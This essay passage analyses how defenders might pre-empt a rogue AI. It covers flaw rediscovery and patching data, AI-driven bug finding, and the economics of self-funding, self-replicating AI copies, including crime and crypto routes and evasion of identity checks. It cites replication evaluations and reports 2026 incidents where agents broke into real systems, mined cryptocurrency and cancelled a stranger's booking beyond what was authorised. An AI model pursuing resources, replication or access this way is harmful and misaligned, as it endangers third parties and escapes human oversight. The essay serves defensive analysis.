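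Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly, because the world would then probably contain many systems of similar ability that people could adjust until they cooperated. He feared a *hard takeoff*, in which a system goes from modest to overwhelming ability in perhaps a month. To argue that this was plausible, he pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. In a hard takeoff, nobody would control any AI soon after the first useful one appeared, so distributing copies would not create a benign majority.

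Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted part of this reasoning in a message that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI got closer, and took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results. Bostrom (2016) distinguished between kinds of openness in the abstract of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quotes in part. He called openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good, but warned that openness about source code and science could make the race so close that the winner would have no room for safety.

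*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) disagreed with Alexander. Hibbard wanted the public to know how AI works and what people use it for, and hoped to turn opinion against secret, large-scale projects. He connected takeoff speed with the computing resources that the first human-level AI would require. If it requires a lot, a careless individual who downloads the code cannot run it, and the danger comes mainly from wealthy organisations that the public can watch. But then most people could not run a defending AI either, so publishing the code would not by itself give the defenders a majority.

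Yann LeCun is the best-known recent defender of the view that well-intentioned people will build AI systems to police harmful ones. Yoshua Bengio responded to a version of this view in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He describes some people as arguing that if everyone had their own AGI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people.

Bengio replied that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the AI behaves well. A system with an innocent goal can pursue harmful subgoals, such as preventing people from turning it off. Most AIs may therefore be misaligned even if most of their owners are good people, and systems that share a flaw may fail together. Even a majority of benign AIs might not win, because a rogue AI can choose the attack that is hardest to defend against, and the defenders may not find a countermeasure in time. Bengio still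 thinks people should definitely try to find such countermeasures.

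## Software flaws: finding and fixing them before an attacker does

Fixing software flaws before a rogue AI can exploit them is the clearest example of pre-emption. It is also the best measured, because security researchers have counted flaws and fixes for decades. Most of the careful studies date from before AI systems could search for flaws on their own, and they suggest that defenders only slowly reduced the supply of flaws an attacker could use. AI systems now find flaws much faster, but fixes have lagged far behind.

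Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws. An attacker secretly knows ten of them, and the defenders find and fix 100. If both sides search at random, the defenders will, on average, fix one of the attacker's ten, leaving nine. The other 99 fixes don't reduce the number of flaws the attacker can exploit now. They may still help later, because they leave fewer flaws for the attacker to find, but that matters little if the supply of flaws is practically endless.

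### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers rarely let anyone study their zero-days, but a private research group gave its records to RAND, a US research organisation, which treated the group as a stand-in for a government's hackers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) analyses 207 exploits (programs that use a flaw) that the group gathered between 2002 and 2016, along with the flaws themselves.

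To measure overlap, the RAND researchers divided the period into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they counted how many of the group's flaws other people had found and made public. They then removed those flaws and added the group's new finds before the next count. The median share removed was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the full 14 years, outsiders found and made public 40% of the flaws.

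RAND wanted to know whether a government should keep the flaws it finds or report them to the software's maker. The data are incomplete for that purpose because they leave out flaws that the government's enemies also know and keep secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises roughly this objection, and adds that the sample is small and may not be typical. The figure fits the question of pre-emption better, because the research group can stand for an attacker with a private stock of flaws, and the companies and bug hunters who publish their finds can stand for the defenders who reduce that stock.

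Suppose an attacker holds 100 flaws and finds no more. If defenders find 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, the attacker has 94 left after one year and about 75 after five (100 × 0.943^5). If AI raises that rate to 60%, the attacker has 40 left after one year and about one after five. Nobody has measured a rate of 60%, but the example shows how much faster the attacker's stock would shrink if AI raised the overlap between the flaws defenders find and those the attacker holds.

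The rate before AI may have been higher than 5.7%. RAND's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* gives the average life of a flaw in the same collection as 6.9 years, and a quarter of the flaws lasted no more than about a year and a half. If flaws disappeared at a steady rate with an average life of 6.9 years, 48 of the attacker's 100 would remain after five years. The two results probably differ partly because the 5.7% annual figure covers a whole stockpile, including old flaws that everyone else has missed for years.

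Products that many people search for flaws also have higher rediscovery rates. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 serious flaws and found that a second, independent party had also reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Google's browser Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the phone system Android (77 of 352). The encryption library OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. An earlier version of the study put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher because it counted some repeat reports from Google's own testing system or from the same person.

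These rates cover only the time between the first report and the public fix, because almost nobody reports a flaw that is already public. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first. Two searchers often seem to find the same flaw at nearly the same time. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before Google and a Finnish security firm separately found it within a few days of each other.

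Similar tools may be part of the reason. Herr and colleagues observe that many repeat finds come from people using similar or even identical methods. If attackers and defenders both search with similarly trained AI models, their finds should overlap more. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool reportedly identified, on its own, code patterns matching four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a networking program, later fixed in a single release. One program is weak evidence, but four in six is far above any rate in the older studies.

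Defenders are most likely to find the same flaws as a rogue AI if it is an escaped copy of the model they use, because it would tend to look where they have already looked. They would then, however, have reason to doubt their own copies. The worst case is a rogue AI more capable than the defenders' models. Skilled attackers have always been able to exploit flaws that others pass over, for example by combining several minor ones, so a more capable rogue AI could know of many flaws that weaker defenders never find or don't think worth fixing.

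### From a fix to a repaired computer

When a defender finds one of the attacker's flaws, the attacker can still use it on every computer that lacks the fix. Let s be the share of the attacker's flaws that no defender has found, and p the share of computers whose owners install each fix. Measured against its original value, the attacker's stock is then worth

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)

The table applies this to the attacker with 100 flaws after five years. The middle column uses the Android rate, the highest Herr and colleagues measured, as if it held every year.

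| Share of computers with the fix | Defenders find 5.7% a year | Defenders find 21.9% a year | Defenders find 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 29 | 1 |
| 80% | 80 | 43 | 21 |
| 50% | 87 | 65 | 51 |

The number of owners who install the fixes hardly matters when overlap is low, because most of the attacker's flaws have no fix, but it almost entirely determines the outcome when overlap is high. In that case, if defenders find 60% of flaws a year but fixes reach only half of the computers, the attacker keeps half of what it had, and even finding every flaw would not reduce that. The calculation also assumes that fixes work. Among open-source security fixes examined in 2017, 7% failed to close the hole completely and nearly 5% damaged the software in some other way.

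A published fix can even make things worse for a while, because it tells every attacker that the flaw exists. In 2005 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out when a researcher who has found a flaw should report it. If the researcher stays silent and nobody else ever finds the flaw, no one suffers. If an attacker finds it, a few people exploit it in secret until somebody notices, and the flaw then becomes public anyway. Let C_priv be the cost of the break-ins during the secret period, C_pub the cost of the break-ins after the flaw becomes public, and p_r the probability that an attacker finds it. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

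p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attacks during the secret period do a quarter as much damage as attacks during the public one, disclosing a flaw is better than staying silent only if p_r, the probability that someone else will rediscover it, is above 80%. At the rediscovery rates researchers have measured, most flaws would not reach that threshold within any reasonable time, so silence would be the better choice.

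AI changes every term in the inequality. A rogue AI that can search most of the world's software cheaply raises the probability that somebody hostile finds the flaw, and it may do far more damage in secret than a small circle of criminals would. Both changes favour reporting the flaw, as does anything that gets fixes installed quickly, because it reduces the harm from going public. Defenders therefore need owners to install fixes before an attack, unless they are allowed to enter other people's computers and make the repairs themselves.

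### Whether the supply of flaws runs low

In the depletion model, people find flaws less often as fewer remain. Rescorla tested for this pattern in 1,391 software flaws from a US government database, checking whether people found fewer of them as a program, or a flaw, grew older.

He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery. The quarterly counts for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no significant trend, whether he fitted a straight line or a decaying curve. When he grouped flaws by the year developers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group declined clearly. He concluded that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, years of finding and fixing flaws have not visibly reduced the number left for an attacker.

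The database was a weak basis for this test because it recorded when a flaw was published but not when it entered the program. Rescorla had to infer that date from the earliest version listed as affected. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better records. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority, and dated each flaw by going through old versions of the code by hand.

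The study covers 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 (62%) had been in the code from the beginning. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Only one of the seven statistical models used in the analysis fitted acceptably. Under that model, an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which implies a total of about 129, with about 42 still undiscovered.

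So the supply of flaws can run down, but slowly. Half of the original flaws in the study took at least 2.6 years to be found, even though the project's developers had audited their code thoroughly before the study began. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had estimated a faster decline a year earlier, but a note on that paper now says that depletion starts later and is slower than it predicted. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, and found that both become less vulnerable with age.

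A low or falling number of reports could also reflect how little people were searching. Ozment and Schechter could not correct for this, because nobody records the hours spent on it. In OpenSSL, the number of known flaws rose as the software improved. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), its developers tripled their monthly code changes after a security crisis and had found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016, while making the code much simpler.

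Ablon gives two possible explanations for the low overlap in RAND's data, and they have opposite implications for AI. One is that flaws are dense, with thousands in every large program, so two searchers seldom find the same one. Removing a great many would still leave an attacker with plenty. The other is that flaws are scarce but hard to find, so each searcher finds too few for much overlap. In that case, AI could find most of them, leaving few for an attacker. OpenBSD looks more like the second case. Ordinary software, which has had much less attention, may be closer to the first.

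### What AI bug-finding has achieved

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The finalists' automatic systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that until then only attackers had known about. Google's analysts already had signs that attackers were preparing to use it, which helped direct the search. With such intelligence, defenders can find far more of the flaws that attackers know about than they would by searching at random.

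A far larger effort began in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and fix flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them.

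As part of the project, the model scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a secondary account of the May results, says the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms checked 1,752 and confirmed 90.6%. If this rate held for all 6,202, about 5,600 would be real.

Later counts, however, showed few fixes. In September the security company VulnCheck examined a public ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has reported to developers. By then the model had produced 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger, and developers had fixed 202. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the total had risen to 37,966 findings, with 7,349 flaws in the ledger and 5,276 validated, but that developers had fixed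 only 217, 15 more than in September.

Counts that include Anthropic's partners look better. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found 5,500 more in open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released over 9,300 fixes and that the data came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher.

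| Count | Flaws found | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source findings, September (VulnCheck) | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| Open-source findings, November (Poireault) | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Validated flaws in the ledger, November (Poireault) | 5,276 | 217 | 4.1% |
| Partners and open source together, October (CNA, Punto Informatico) | about 135,000 | over 9,300 | 6.9% |

The lowest percentages make the project look worse than it is, because most of the findings they count are candidates that nobody has checked. The ledger also cannot contain every fix. According to Build Fast with AI, Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total number of fixes for all projects. Companies that repair their own software don't need to go through Anthropic. But even by the most favourable count, more than nine out of ten verified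 flaws remain unfixed.

Anthropic's figures depend heavily on its own reporting. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. VulnCheck questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of checked findings are real, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, also received false reports. But a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first. The ledger had 1,654 duplicates by November. If most came from other people's searches, that would suggest substantial overlap between their findings and Anthropic's, but some may be the same find counted twice.

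The delay arises because someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report that the maintainer can use, and avoid sending more reports than the maintainer can read. Anthropic describes independent human review as the slowest step. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and if a maintainer can check only three flaws a week, a model that finds them a hundred times faster won't speed up the fixes. In the depletion model, k is the speed of the whole process, so it can't exceed the speed at which the maintainer checks flaws. AI systems could take over more of the checking and repair, as they did in DARPA's competition, but the organisers there had built automatic tests for every fix. Without such tests, a maintainer has to decide whether to trust each fix.

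Finding flaws faster than people can fix them is also dangerous, because it builds up a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws. A list of several thousand would be very valuable to an attacker who stole it, and a misaligned AI that had helped compile it might already have access.

### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic's approach depends on defenders getting a capable model before attackers do. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced. In October it merged the project with a second programme that had given vetted security teams versions of its other models with fewer safeguards. CNA describes three tiers:

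- Defense, for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins, is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- Red Team adds authorised test attacks, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialized has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

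Punto Informatico notes that anyone can still use the company's public models, with restrictions, to look for flaws in their own code. This matters because a small project with a few users may never pass a vetting process, and a rogue AI can run on those users' computers as well as on a bank's.

Defenders keep this advantage only while attackers lack an equally good model. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, restricting access to it gives defenders a much smaller lead than Anthropic's account suggests, because attackers can use other models. The programme would still be useful, since it pays for searches and organises repairs that might otherwise not happen. But most of the verified flaws were still unfixed months later, so defenders have used only a small part of whatever lead they had.

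### New code and new flaws

New or changed code can add flaws while defenders are removing old ones. In the depletion model, 100 new openings a month kept the removable stock at about 144. If AI tools led developers to write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the stock would settle at about 430 unless removal also became faster.

Experience with human programmers gives no reason to assume that new code is safer. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code, even though the two projects they studied improved overall. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted 8.6 reported flaws per million lines in the original code and from zero to 33 per million in later additions. The additions with the highest rate included new encryption software, and part of the difference may be that people searched it harder because so much depends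 on it.

All of these studies end by 2020, before AI systems wrote much code, so they don't show whether AI-written code has more or fewer flaws per line. That will depend partly on when developers check the code. If an AI system finds a flaw before release, developers can fix it without announcing it publicly or waiting for millions of owners to install an update, and attackers never get the chance to use it. Searching for flaws can therefore achieve a lot in new software, even though it achieves little in old software because people are slow to repair it. But new software replaces old only gradually. After seven and a half years and 14 new versions, 61% of the lines in OpenBSD were the same as at the start.

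### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders would not have to worry about overlap if they could remove every flaw of a certain kind at once, including those nobody had found. Two methods aim to do this. In *formal verification*, engineers write down exactly what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. *Memory-safe* programming languages stop a program from reading or changing parts of the computer's memory it should not access, which prevents a large group of common errors. Both methods also protect against a more intelligent attacker, within the limits of the proof or the language.

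Peterson, Miller and Duettmann give seL4 as their best example of formal verification. It is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. They report that it has a formal proof of security and withstood a full-scale simulated attack that no other software had survived. They also note that its security depends on assumptions that are not strictly true, such as that the mathematical model of the hardware is accurate. A proof also covers only what the engineers specified, so if they forgot a requirement, provably correct code can still let an attacker in.

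Memory-safe languages cover more software but prevent fewer kinds of flaw. In RAND's collection of 207 flaws, Ablon counted 110 cases of memory corruption, 41 of mismanaged memory and 67 logic errors, with some flaws apparently in more than one group. Safe languages do not prevent logic errors, which are mistakes in the program's logic, such as failing to check properly who is asking for access. If perfect use of these languages had removed everything except the logic errors, about a third of the collection would have remained. At 5.7% a year, ordinary bug-finding would need about 19 years to remove as many flaws. This comparison assumes the best case for safe languages, which may not prevent every case of mismanaged memory.

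The benefit also varies between projects. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, an informal analysis, found that unsafe use of memory caused fewer than half of OpenBSD's security bugs, a much smaller share than Microsoft and Mozilla found in their own software. A project that already handles memory carefully has less to gain from changing its programming language, and its developers would have to make sure the change did not introduce other kinds of error.

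Cost and habit have kept both methods rare. Peterson and colleagues argue that small software projects in particular neglect them because the world is not yet hostile enough to make secure systems worthwhile. Attackers concentrate on large targets, so a new project can follow the usual insecure practices and remain safe. By the time it has grown enough to attract attacks, it has the resources to manage the damage without correcting the design.

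AI may change this by making bugs easier to find, because an attacker that can search thousands of programs at once has little reason to skip the small ones. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues expected attack software to discover new flaws while in contact with its target, probably before AGI, and thought that the prevailing software designs would not survive it. They saw a benefit in insecure projects of every size suffering early, since this would give developers a reason to build differently. They also feared that the attacks could destroy so much existing software that rebuilding would become harder.

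AI systems could make secure design easier by translating old programs into safer languages and drafting proofs that software meets its specification. A computer can check these proofs, so engineers would not have to trust the AI that wrote them, though they would still have to read the specification and confirm that it describes what they want. This makes an AI's proofs easier to accept than its ordinary repairs, which require a maintainer to judge whether the new code is sound. The work would have to start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Peterson and colleagues considered rebuilding the electricity grid's software on capability-based security by far the most urgent of their recommendations, since damage from an attack there could take months or years to repair.

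## Money, jobs and computing power

Fixing software flaws reduces the number of computers a rogue AI can take over, but the AI could also rent computers. To do that it needs money, which it can earn by working or get through theft and fraud. Benign AI systems can slow its growth by competing for the same jobs and computers. Competition works well against a rogue AI that earns its money legally, but much less well against one that steals it.

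### How income turns into copies

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe one that pays for its own operation, so that it keeps running even if the person who started it loses interest. It breaks even when its expected income R covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

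An agent has to spend money to run its model, use outside tools, rent servers, pay transaction fees and repeat failed work. If its income only just covers these costs, it can survive but cannot grow.

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 100 copies, spends each month's income on computers for the next month, and always faces the same prices. Let r be a month's income divided by that month's computing cost. After t months the number of copies is

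N(t) = 100·r^t

and it doubles every ln 2 / ln r months. If income is 1.5 times the cost, the AI doubles in about 1.7 months. If competition cuts the ratio to 1.02, doubling takes about 35 months.

| Income divided by computing cost | Months to double | Copies after a year | Share of copies investigators must shut down each month to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | about 13,000 | 33% |
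| 1.2 | 3.8 | about 890 | 17% |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | about 310 | 9% |
| 1.02 | 35 | about 127 | 2% |

Qu and colleagues state that a population of self-copying agents persists only if new copies start faster than others can shut them down. The last column is based on this condition. If investigators remove a share d of the copies every month, the population grows only when r(1 − d) is above 1. So, as in the depletion model, competition only has to slow the rogue AI's growth enough for a modest rate of shutdowns to stop it.

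Small changes in price can bring an AI copy's earnings close to its running costs. If a copy earns $1,500 a month and costs $1,000 to run, the ratio of earnings to costs is 1.5. If pay for its work then falls by a fifth, to $1,200, and an 18% rise in the price of computing lifts its costs to about $1,180, the ratio drops to 1.02.

### Why competition lowers the ratio

A company with a benign AI of similar ability could make the same $500 a month from each copy, so it has a reason to run more copies until most of the profit is gone. These copies occupy jobs and computing power across the whole economy, which lowers pay for the work and raises the price of computers.

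People worried about rogue AI may have little to add by filling profitable niches themselves, because businesses already do this. A safety organisation that started selling translation, for example, would hardly change the price. It could add more by making it difficult for the AI systems that fill these niches to collude with a rogue AI, since they offer no protection if they hand over their earnings to it.

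Drexler's distinction between capability and advantage also applies to earnings. A model that could write like a person would have earned a great deal in 2011, when no other model could, but would earn little now if it had to compete with larger models funded by governments or large companies. Improvements in AI that are available to everyone don't help a rogue AI much, because they also lower the price of its work.

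The ratio may also change as the rogue AI grows. *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on detecting escaped AI from public information, notes that an agent with more computing power becomes more capable, which creates a feedback loop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that copies that make money more efficiently or evade detection better will outcompete the rest. Both effects would raise r over time. But many copies also compete with each other for work, and more activity gives investigators more to find.

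A rogue AI has costs that honest competitors do not. It has no legal identity, so it has to find customers who will pay an unknown seller and suppliers who will accept an unknown buyer. It also saves money by paying no tax and no human supervisors. If the extra costs exceed the savings, the rogue AI loses money in a market where benign systems just break even.

### What agents can already do

In July 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed studying this kind of growth. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR's framework covered whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. Income could come from freelance work or cybercrime. The framework did not require the AI to be able to escape from its developer, because copies could also get out in other ways, such as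 a person stealing them.

In 2024 METR developed this into the *rogue replication* threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a danger distinct from people misusing AI. Investigators can't shut down a population of these agents from a single point. They have to disable every copy, because any that remain can start again.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures some of the necessary skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks required for financial services. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computers, and were weaker at installing copies of themselves on those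 computers and keeping access to them. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

AI agents improved quickly at one of the weaker steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16% and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of attempts. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. Excluding refusals makes sense when assessing a rogue AI, which would have no reason to refuse.

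The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they copied those of Qwen, a model anyone can download. Smaller Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, a single instruction started a Qwen model on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies spread to Finland and India, all within two hours and 41 minutes and without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

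The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no further defences, and they had the hardware the models needed. Even the smaller Qwen models ran on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest used two. An ordinary home or office computer could not have run these copies, although a rogue AI might still use it to hide its traffic or steal passwords. To grow by theft, a rogue AI would therefore need the much smaller number of computers with powerful chips. Benign systems could secure those first, at least until models of this ability run on cheaper machines.

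In June 2026, a month after these results, *Signals in the Noise* still described current agents as unable to replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It based this on AISI's work from 2025. Air and colleagues' demonstration weakens that judgement about the copying itself, but not about finding suitable computers in the real world, paying for them and staying hidden.

Evidence that agents can earn a steady income is thinner. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in 2025. They also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had cost a dollar an hour to run, roughly the lowest figure they give for a current system, the week would have cost $168, and the ratio of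 income to cost would have been about 1.2. But this is a single report, the agent's actual costs are unknown, and another 2,000 posts would probably earn less. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive test yet measures both what agents earn and what they spend.

Agents have improved since the freelance test. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, including work that would take a person weeks. In the same assessment, METR found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. If that is still true, agents are closer to earning money as programmers than to running a criminal business that police are looking for.

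Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### Niches that honest systems leave empty

Critics of pre-emption object that benign systems can compete only for legal opportunities, while stealing can be very profitable. However many AI translators and programmers the benign side runs, a rogue AI can still break into banks and data centres, trade on illegal markets, or hire people with stolen money.

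In the depletion model, there was a fraction of openings that no benign actor could remove, and the growth calculation shows how much such a fraction can matter. If the rogue AI whose income is only 1.02 times the cost of its computers steals a third of them instead of renting them, it pays for only two thirds. Its ratio of income to cost rises to 1.53, and it grows slightly faster than it did before the benign systems started competing.

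Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, gives some idea of the money available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a gang of ten people that attempts 200 attacks a year. If 6.4% succeed and bring in an average of $165,000 each, the gang collects about $2.1 million. The same reasoning applied to all ransomware gives roughly $600 million a year.

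At a dollar an hour, running one copy of an AI around the clock costs $8,760 a year. One gang's revenue would pay for about 240 copies, and the whole trade's revenue would pay for about 68,000. These are upper estimates, because they ignore the criminals' other costs, and the most capable models may cost far more to run. Even so, a rogue AI could probably pay for many copies of itself with a small share of the revenue from existing crime.

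Existing crime may also understate how much a misaligned AI could make from it. In the model, each gang member earns around $150,000 a year after costs, which is not unusual for a security expert in Western Europe or the United States. Many people with the skills can earn as much legally, which limits how many turn to crime. Much smaller thefts would be worthwhile for an AI that costs a dollar an hour. Human criminals using AI would presumably compete for these thefts too, which would lower the returns but do little to make people safer.

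The critics also argue that an AI may not need much money to take over. A few hundred copies might be enough if the plan depends on winning officials' trust or on a weapon that is cheap to make. Competition for jobs would not stop such a plan unless it left the AI unable to run at all. This objection seems right, so economic pre-emption offers only limited protection. By slowing a rogue AI's growth, it helps against one that must become large before it is dangerous, and gives investigators more time to find one that is dangerous while still small.

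### Closing the illegal routes

Defenders can reply that they can close an illegal niche without occupying it. Banks can use AI to spot fraudulent payments, and companies can secure accounts so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. They need no special permission, since they are protecting their own systems and customers.

In the ransomware model, cutting the success rate from 6.4% to 1.6% would reduce a gang's takings from $2.1 million to about $530,000. However, an AI could make up the difference by attempting four times as many attacks, which would take it little extra effort. Defenders therefore also need to make repeated attempts harder, for example by linking attacks that share a method or a payment address, so that each failure makes the next attempt more likely to fail.

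A rogue AI that steals money cannot use it to grow until it buys or rents computers. This gives defenders a second chance to stop it, and perhaps a better one, because far fewer companies rent out powerful chips than can fall victim to fraud. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and look for unusual use. If chip makers and their customers also kept track of new chips, they could shut rogue AI out of most of the supply, and it would fall further behind as chips better than its own came out.

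Cryptocurrency makes such checks harder. Whoever holds the secret key to a wallet controls the money, so an agent can hold funds without using a bank or giving a name. As Qu and colleagues note, nobody can disable a wallet through the currency's own rules, and some AI services and cloud companies already accept cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that developers should treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, partly because it is a step towards self-replication. But keeping cryptocurrency from well-behaved agents will not stop a rogue one from opening a wallet. Checks by the companies that sell computing power would be more effective, provided that nearly all of them took part.

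Stricter identity checks turn away more legitimate customers, and a rogue AI may be able to pay a person to pass them on its behalf. Better security should make theft and fraud much less profitable, but it is unlikely to make them as unprofitable as competition can make ordinary work. How much a rogue AI can still exploit will depend heavily on the least careful banks and cloud companies.

### What agents obtained in 2026

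In 2026, several AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. They found the kind of openings that a rogue AI would use to build up resources of its own, though none of them was such an AI. The largest case was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Some cases were minor. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man whose AI assistant found a flaw in a gym-class booking system and booked him into classes months beyond the usual limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's place.

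An AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba mined cryptocurrency on the company's machines during training. According to TechRound, the public noticed after an outside researcher posted part of Alibaba's technical report. Mining converts computing power directly into income. It is so competitive that it rarely makes a profit on rented machines, but an agent can keep all the income if it uses somebody else's machines without paying. The case also fell into a legal gap, because laws against unauthorised mining assume that the computers belong to another party.

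Anthropic found more serious cases when it checked its own tests after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the access open.

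- In four runs, Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and other credentials from one company, along with access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to get further into its network. The website that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour.
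- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary security measures could have fixed some of these weaknesses in advance.

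Only one of the episodes involved an attempt to get money. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, and it tried several ways of raising the money to pay for one, all of which failed. The lack of money delayed the agent but did not stop it, because it then found a free service that let it do without the number.

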